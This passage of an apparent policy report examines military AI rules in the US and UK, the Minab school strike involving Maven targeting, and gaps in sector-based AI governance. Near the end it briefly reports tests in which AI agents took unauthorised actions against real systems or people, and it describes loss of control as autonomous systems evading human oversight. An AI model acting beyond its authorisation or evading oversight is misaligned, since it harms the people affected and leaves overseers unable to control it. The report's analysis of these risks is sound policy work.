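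The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are older and stricter. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt.

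The deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense says this could mean that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that every one that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking how the department was carrying out the updated policy and got no clear answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the review works.

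### Speed as a policy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026), signed an AI strategy that directs officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It also says the armed forces should receive new commercial models within 30 days of public release. A three-month safety evaluation that began on release would therefore finish about two months after the armed forces started using the model.

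The strategy measures success by speed of deployment, use of the systems and effect on missions. Its public text includes no measure of errors or civilian harm. The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Hegseth told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, but he did not repeal the 2022 pathway, the five principles or Directive 3000.09 by name. Laws passed by Congress, including those on testing major weapons, still apply, and so does the law of war. The department's voluntary promises are now much weaker, even where the documents have not been withdrawn.

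Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that a presidential memorandum later ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, says the memorandum aims in part to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned against a revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Some revision is reasonable, since the technology has changed a great deal since 2023. The existing review and its waiver remain in force until the Pentagon issues a new text.

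### Britain's "aiming point"

British rules, as written, are more demanding. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires staff to rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of its ethical risks. The rating determines who must approve that use.

| Risk that remains after precautions | Who approves the use |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
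| Major | A body overseeing the whole of defence, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army |

Each organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and send the ministry's leadership an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, staff must withdraw it until the right level of management has reviewed it. These rules rate risks and commit named people to action, which is more than most of the sector documents described earlier do.

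The cover note softens some of this by describing the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state". It instructs organisations that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, says the toolkit for rating risks is not available to the public.

*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's own account of its progress, reports that seventeen organisations had appointed the required officers and over half had introduced ethics guidance and training. But the work was at "a formative stage", and the most serious problem was a shortage of qualified people. The account draws on the organisations' reports about themselves. It does not give the number of systems refused, withdrawn or referred to ministers, though the ministry could publish these totals without revealing any weapon's weaknesses. An ethics panel that includes critics of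 the ministry has met ten times, but it can only advise.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182, including 168 children.

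Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that an initial inquiry pointed to the US military and that an intelligence error was the probable cause. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school since at least 2016, according to a CNN report summarised by Particle News. CNN's sources later said that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon's targeting platform had built-in alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts a September Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed staffing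 cuts and overreliance on AI.

The AI is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite images and other intelligence into one picture, identifies which unit could best strike a target, and suggests how to carry out the strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg's finding that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans approved the strike.

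These accounts can all be true. Software can work as designed and still pass on a false record, and the person who approves the strike may be looking at the same record. Semafor notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who didn't compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this. Investigators sent them in April to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. According to KEYT, an official told CNN that the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and needed more study. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

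If the press accounts are right, a plan could have required three fairly simple safeguards. First, the targeting system would block any target whose intelligence was older than a set limit until an analyst had rechecked it, whereas the reported alerts evidently let officials carry on. Second, software would compare each target with public maps and send any conflict to a person. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour this safeguard. Third, anyone who overrode a warning would have to sign for the override, and a reviewer outside the chain of command would receive a count of overrides.

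Rechecking the targets would have taken time, but it was probably feasible. Newsweek reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare recent and older images of each site, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. The United States and Israel chose when to attack, so analysts could have done much of this work beforehand.

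None of the existing American plans clearly required a review of a system like Maven. Directive 3000.09 is mainly about weapons that act without further human intervention, while Maven recommends targets to people. The British rules would probably cover such a system because they give special attention to any AI used in the application of force. But a defence plan has to cover the data as well as the model, since even a careful review of the software could miss an error in a database that people maintain. Pacific Gas and Electric's safety plan had a similar problem because it relied on wrong records of the company's pipe.

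### Who could say no

Legislatures have the most power because they control budgets and can write safeguards into laws that the Barrier Removal Board can't waive, but they struggle to get information. American lawmakers demanded the Minab findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and more than four months later the Pentagon had not published them. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office also missed Congress's 60-day deadline to report on how a reorganisation had affected its work, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Lawmakers could withhold money for new targeting software until such reports arrive.

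The testing office has become a weaker check. Hegseth ordered it to cut staff in May 2025, when it was overseeing 173 weapon programmes, most not specifically about AI. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more programmes to oversee than before, some in fields they didn't know.

Inspectors general can see secret evidence, which most outsiders can't. The Department of War Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists a classified evaluation of how one intelligence agency was integrating Maven, dated 10 February, 18 days before the strike. That evaluation may or may not have identified the problems that contributed to the deaths in Minab. An inspector general can only recommend changes, not switch a system off.

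AI suppliers have tried to set limits through their contracts. Anthropic refused to license its models for unrestricted military use, arguing that they were not reliable enough for lethal decisions, according to Particle News. The January strategy would remove this check by putting "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. A serious argument for the clause is that elected governments should decide how to fight, and a company can change its terms whenever its interests change. But a model may be too unreliable for many lawful uses, and the supplier may know this better than the buyer.

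Contract limits are also hard to enforce when the military uses a model in secret. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the Minab strike, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). A more practical contract term might require the supplier to state the conditions in which it has tested a model, and the military to report failures to the supplier.

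Agreements between states are even weaker checks. NATO has principles for the responsible use of AI, and more than 50 countries have endorsed a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI, but neither provides for inspectors or penalties. Allies may have more influence as customers. Under JSP 936, British officers must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy before using it, so Britain could refuse an American system that lacked adequate evidence, if it were willing to go without that system.

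Armed forces argue that outside review can lead to deaths. An enemy who learned which images confuse a targeting system could hide missile launchers from it, and a ship under attack can't wait for a review. Both points are sound, but they apply to some decisions much more than others. Secrecy is a reason to use reviewers with security clearance, as the Maven evaluation did, and speed matters far less in decisions about fixed sites, such as a building that had been a school for about ten years.

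A legislature could require the defence ministry to write a plan and let an outside office with security clearance reject the plan or suspend an AI system. The office would report to a legislative committee in secret and publish only totals, such as the number of systems it had suspended. Commanders could override a suspension in an emergency for perhaps seven days, if they told the committee why. A targeting system without an approved plan could display intelligence but not recommend targets.

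## Which AI risks do sector plans miss?

A sector plan covers one industry's use of AI, so it can easily miss a fault in a model that several industries share, a defect that only the model's developer can correct, and a harm that no regulator is responsible for preventing. Two studies from 2026 show similar gaps in existing rules. US federal documents on AI give little attention to finance and health care compared with how vulnerable experts think those sectors are, and few countries have binding rules for the developers of general-purpose models.

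### What the official documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI, including laws, bills and executive orders, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had recorded in a database which of 14 sectors and 24 risks each document mentioned, and in how much detail. The paper compared these records with a survey in which 272 experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. The table shows the most and least covered sectors, with finance and health care for comparison.

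| Sector | Documents that mention it | Documents that describe detailed measures for it |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 |
| Public administration | 392 | 269 |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 |
| Management, administrative and support services | 36 | 0 |
| Accommodation, food and other services | 33 | 2 |

The experts gave finance a median rating of 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. Finance and health care had the largest gaps between vulnerability and coverage. Hotels and restaurants received even less attention, but they have been slower to adopt AI.

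Only nine documents mentioned risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and only one of those went into detail. Sixteen mentioned that AI might make human work less valued, but none set out detailed measures against it. Weak security in AI systems was the most frequently mentioned risk, appearing in 332 documents, but only 73 of those set out detailed measures. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it set out detailed measures, although a single paragraph was usually enough to count as detailed. Similarly, the GAO audit of the 2024 sector assessments found that agencies named risks without measuring them.

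These counts measure how much attention each risk gets, not how well people are protected from it. The database leaves out laws that apply to AI but aren't about it, such as most banking law and medical negligence law. It also counts bills that never passed the same as laws. The period covered ended a month before the US Treasury released its framework of 230 AI controls for financial firms.

The researchers' gap scores also need careful interpretation. They convert the experts' rating to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Finance got the top rating for fraud, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8. The gap would reach zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, and nobody would expect that of a bill about fake political advertisements, for example. Hung and colleagues acknowledge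 this and present the scores as a ranking of sectors, without claiming that finance is badly regulated.

The second study, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), reviews rules outside the United States, in 19 countries and territories and the European Union. None of them is home to a company that builds the most advanced models. The study covers four types of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, ways to evaluate models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions of at least three types, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law.

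The duties that did apply fell on deployers and other firms already regulated for different reasons. A financial regulator can order a bank to test its chatbot because the bank needs a licence, but it has no such power over a developer in California. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally required a developer to evaluate its model. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as they covered what a system can do, so regulators usually can't enforce them until someone causes harm.

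The study is a working paper, and it excludes defence and AI companies' voluntary commitments. It may therefore miss thorough testing that some developers do on their models where no law requires it.

### One fault in three industries

Suppose a hospital group, a bank and a grid operator use the same model, which omits an important line from one document in 1,000. Each organisation checks 500 documents a week, so it finds about one omission every two weeks. The developer updates the model and the error rate rises to four in 1,000, so each organisation finds about two omissions a week.

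A hospital that found two omissions in a week would have little reason to raise the alarm, because at the old error rate chance would produce at least that many in about one week in 11. The same is true of the bank and the grid operator. But together they have found six omissions in 1,500 documents, which chance would produce in fewer than one week in 200. Anyone who saw all three sets of figures would suspect the model, but the health, finance and energy regulators would each see only one set.

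Clinton, the president of the Internet Security Alliance, writes that no mechanism exists to observe how heavily different sectors rely on the same few models, cloud platforms and data sources. Sharing a model also creates risk within a single sector such as banking, but a financial supervisor can compare one bank with another, while nobody routinely compares banks with hospitals.

A failure across industries could also disrupt backup plans that would work in an ordinary emergency. For example, a hospital might plan to hire agency nurses when its AI tools fail, but it might be unable to pay them if the same failure disrupts its bank.

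### A defect the hospital can't repair

Suppose the hospital discovers that the model tends to skip items in the middle of very long records. It can split those records into shorter pieces, have pharmacists check the records, or stop using the tool, but it can't retrain the model. It may not have a contract with the model's developer, because it bought its software from another company that pays to use the model.

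The hospital may also lack the information to investigate. According to Clinton, organisations can't establish where the AI components in their systems came from or how they were tested and modified. AI often comes inside products bought for other purposes, so the hospital might not know it was using a model. Investigators also can't yet reliably reconstruct what information a system had, and how it was set up, when it made a past decision. An inquiry into a patient's death could therefore struggle to find out why the summary was wrong.

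Some dangerous behaviour is hard for any deployer to find. Schwab and colleagues cite tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In ten test runs, the institute recorded AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people nineteen times. Few hospitals or electricity companies could run such tests themselves.

Deployers can still control much of the damage. A grid operator can refuse to connect an AI agent to its circuit breakers, whatever model the agent runs on. Security chiefs consulted by the alliance thought that most of the risk lay in areas such as permissions, data connections and monitoring. According to Clinton, most of the controls they needed were extensions of work their organisations already did. A sector plan can therefore limit the effects of a defect that nobody in the sector can remove.

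### Harms that belong to nobody

A plan by power companies might overlook a company that remotely controls car chargers and electric heating, because it is neither a power station nor a network operator. Yet if that company's software switched on 43,000 home chargers at once, each drawing 7 kilowatts, electricity demand would jump by about 300 MW. A plan by charger manufacturers might not consider the effect on the grid.

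Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament, would close this gap. It would extend the rules for essential services to companies that control at least 300 MW of such demand, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. So governments can extend a sector's rules once they notice that the rules leave out something important.

Other harms are spread across sectors. If law firms, banks and publishers each used AI to replace a tenth of their trainees, each industry's plan could describe its cut as modest, but graduates would face all the cuts at once. Hung and colleagues found only 36 federal documents that mentioned rising inequality or declining job quality, and seven that described detailed measures. A labour ministry is better placed to deal with these harms than any industry.

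### Five sectors with nearly the same list

The Internet Security Alliance's study offers some evidence that industries are working separately on the same problems. Security chiefs from defence, energy, health care, finance and information technology each reported on the difficulties AI was causing in their sector. The alliance fed the five reports into AI tools, which identified eight points on which they nearly matched.

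All five sectors reported that they were adopting AI faster than they could control it, and that an annual assessment can't describe a system that changes between assessments. Small organisations such as rural hospitals face the same attackers as large ones, with far fewer staff. Clinton adds that a failure would have different effects in different sectors, such as harming patients in health care or damaging confidence in finance.

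The agreement may be less impressive than it looks. AI tools asked to find common ground may describe different problems in the same words. Everyone consulted was a security chief, and a group of nurses or bank customers would probably have produced a different list. One of the alliance's eight findings, that all five sectors prefer incentives to uniform mandates, is a policy preference, and an unsurprising one from an industry group.

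Clinton sees the results as a reason to rethink policy based on distinctions between sectors. A narrower conclusion seems safer. If the problems are similar but the consequences differ, one body could define terms, test models and trace components for all sectors. Each sector plan could then focus on matters such as how many missed allergies a hospital should tolerate.

### Common guidance and duties on developers

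The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started on part of the work that sectors have in common. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (April 2026) announced that NIST would adapt its general AI risk framework to all critical infrastructure. The resulting profile is supposed to reconcile the terms that different sectors use and help operators tell suppliers what they need. For example, a water company could specify that an AI system must warn staff and fall back safely when conditions become unusual.

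Shared terms would make it easier to spot failures in different sectors that have the same cause. At present, the three organisations with the faulty model might record a medication error, a missed fraud alert and an alarm fault, and nobody would connect them. But the profile will only guide operators towards practices "to consider". An operator could ignore it, and a developer could refuse an operator's requests.

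Governments could instead put duties on developers, which would deal with a shared defect at its source. The EU's AI Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Smaller countries would find this harder, because they would have to regulate foreign companies they can't license or tax. The writer Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that such countries should focus on how organisations deploy AI.

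Strict rules may also delay access to new models. The opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. This is a drawback, particularly for defenders who need the best models to find security flaws. The percentages don't show how long the delays lasted or whether any prevented harm.

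Sector plans would still be needed if AI developers had duties of their own. A developer can test whether its model tends to omit items from long documents, but it can't test the model on every hospital's records or know how carefully each hospital's doctors read the results.

### Britain's proposals of October 2026

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would come close to creating a common reporting system. Organisations would have to send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The reports would go to both the sector's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, which could then compare incidents in hospitals with those in power companies.

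*Clause 15* (TheyWorkForYou, 2026) records that in February the opposition MP Ben Spencer proposed that these reports also identify new kinds of failure involving autonomous systems, even when someone had prevented the damage. In a statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister said the government was considering how the bill could cover near misses and AI risks that span several organisations. The government is also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

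None of the sector plans described earlier dealt in much detail with loss of control, which *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The proposals extend to this risk, and ministers want better protection against it in essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

The government tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith describes a new clause from the same week that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. The developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier. Smith fairly objects that Parliament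 had very little time to examine such broad powers, but they would let the government question developers, which a sector plan does not. The House of Lords is due to consider the bill again on 7 December.

Even if the bill passes, the fault in the shared model may go undetected. The bill is about cybersecurity, so a summary that omits an allergy might not count as an incident if no attack was involved. Two omissions a week would probably also be too minor to report. One reporting gap that Schwab and colleagues found in their sample is the lack of any mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to qualify. A near-miss rule would help if it covered ordinary errors and required each report to name the model and its version.

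In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers have also explored powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Such a power might be necessary in an emergency, but using it could cause a failure across industries, because hospitals, banks and grid operators that relied on the restricted system would all lose it on the same day.

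New powers also need people to use them. Britain's early child labour laws achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, as the minister recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech on the day of the statement. The factory inspectorate created in 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, but their main job is to test models. Somebody else would have to check how thousands of hospitals and utilities use those models.

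### The case for leaving it to sector regulators

Sector regulators know their firms and already have powers over them. An energy regulator understands why a control room can't simply restart its computers, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn this and similar facts about every other industry. Schwab and colleagues found that about four in five of the bodies in their sample that govern general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. Existing institutions therefore already do most of the governing, though their powers often cover the firms that deploy AI but not those that develop it.

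Under the British bill, several of these regulators could also designate the same company as a critical supplier, and Travers Smith notes that they would have to coordinate their decisions. The health and energy regulators could then supervise a developer together, without a new agency.

This is a good argument for letting sector regulators judge how a firm uses AI, but it is weaker when many industries each depend a little on the same model. If five sectors each used a model for fairly minor work, each regulator might reasonably decide that it wasn't critical, even though its failure would disrupt all five. Regulators also can't coordinate over a shared supplier until they know they share one. Every sector plan could therefore include a list of models like the one already suggested for banks, in a common format. A single public body would compare the lists, and it would need the power to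 demand answers from a developer whose model appeared on several.
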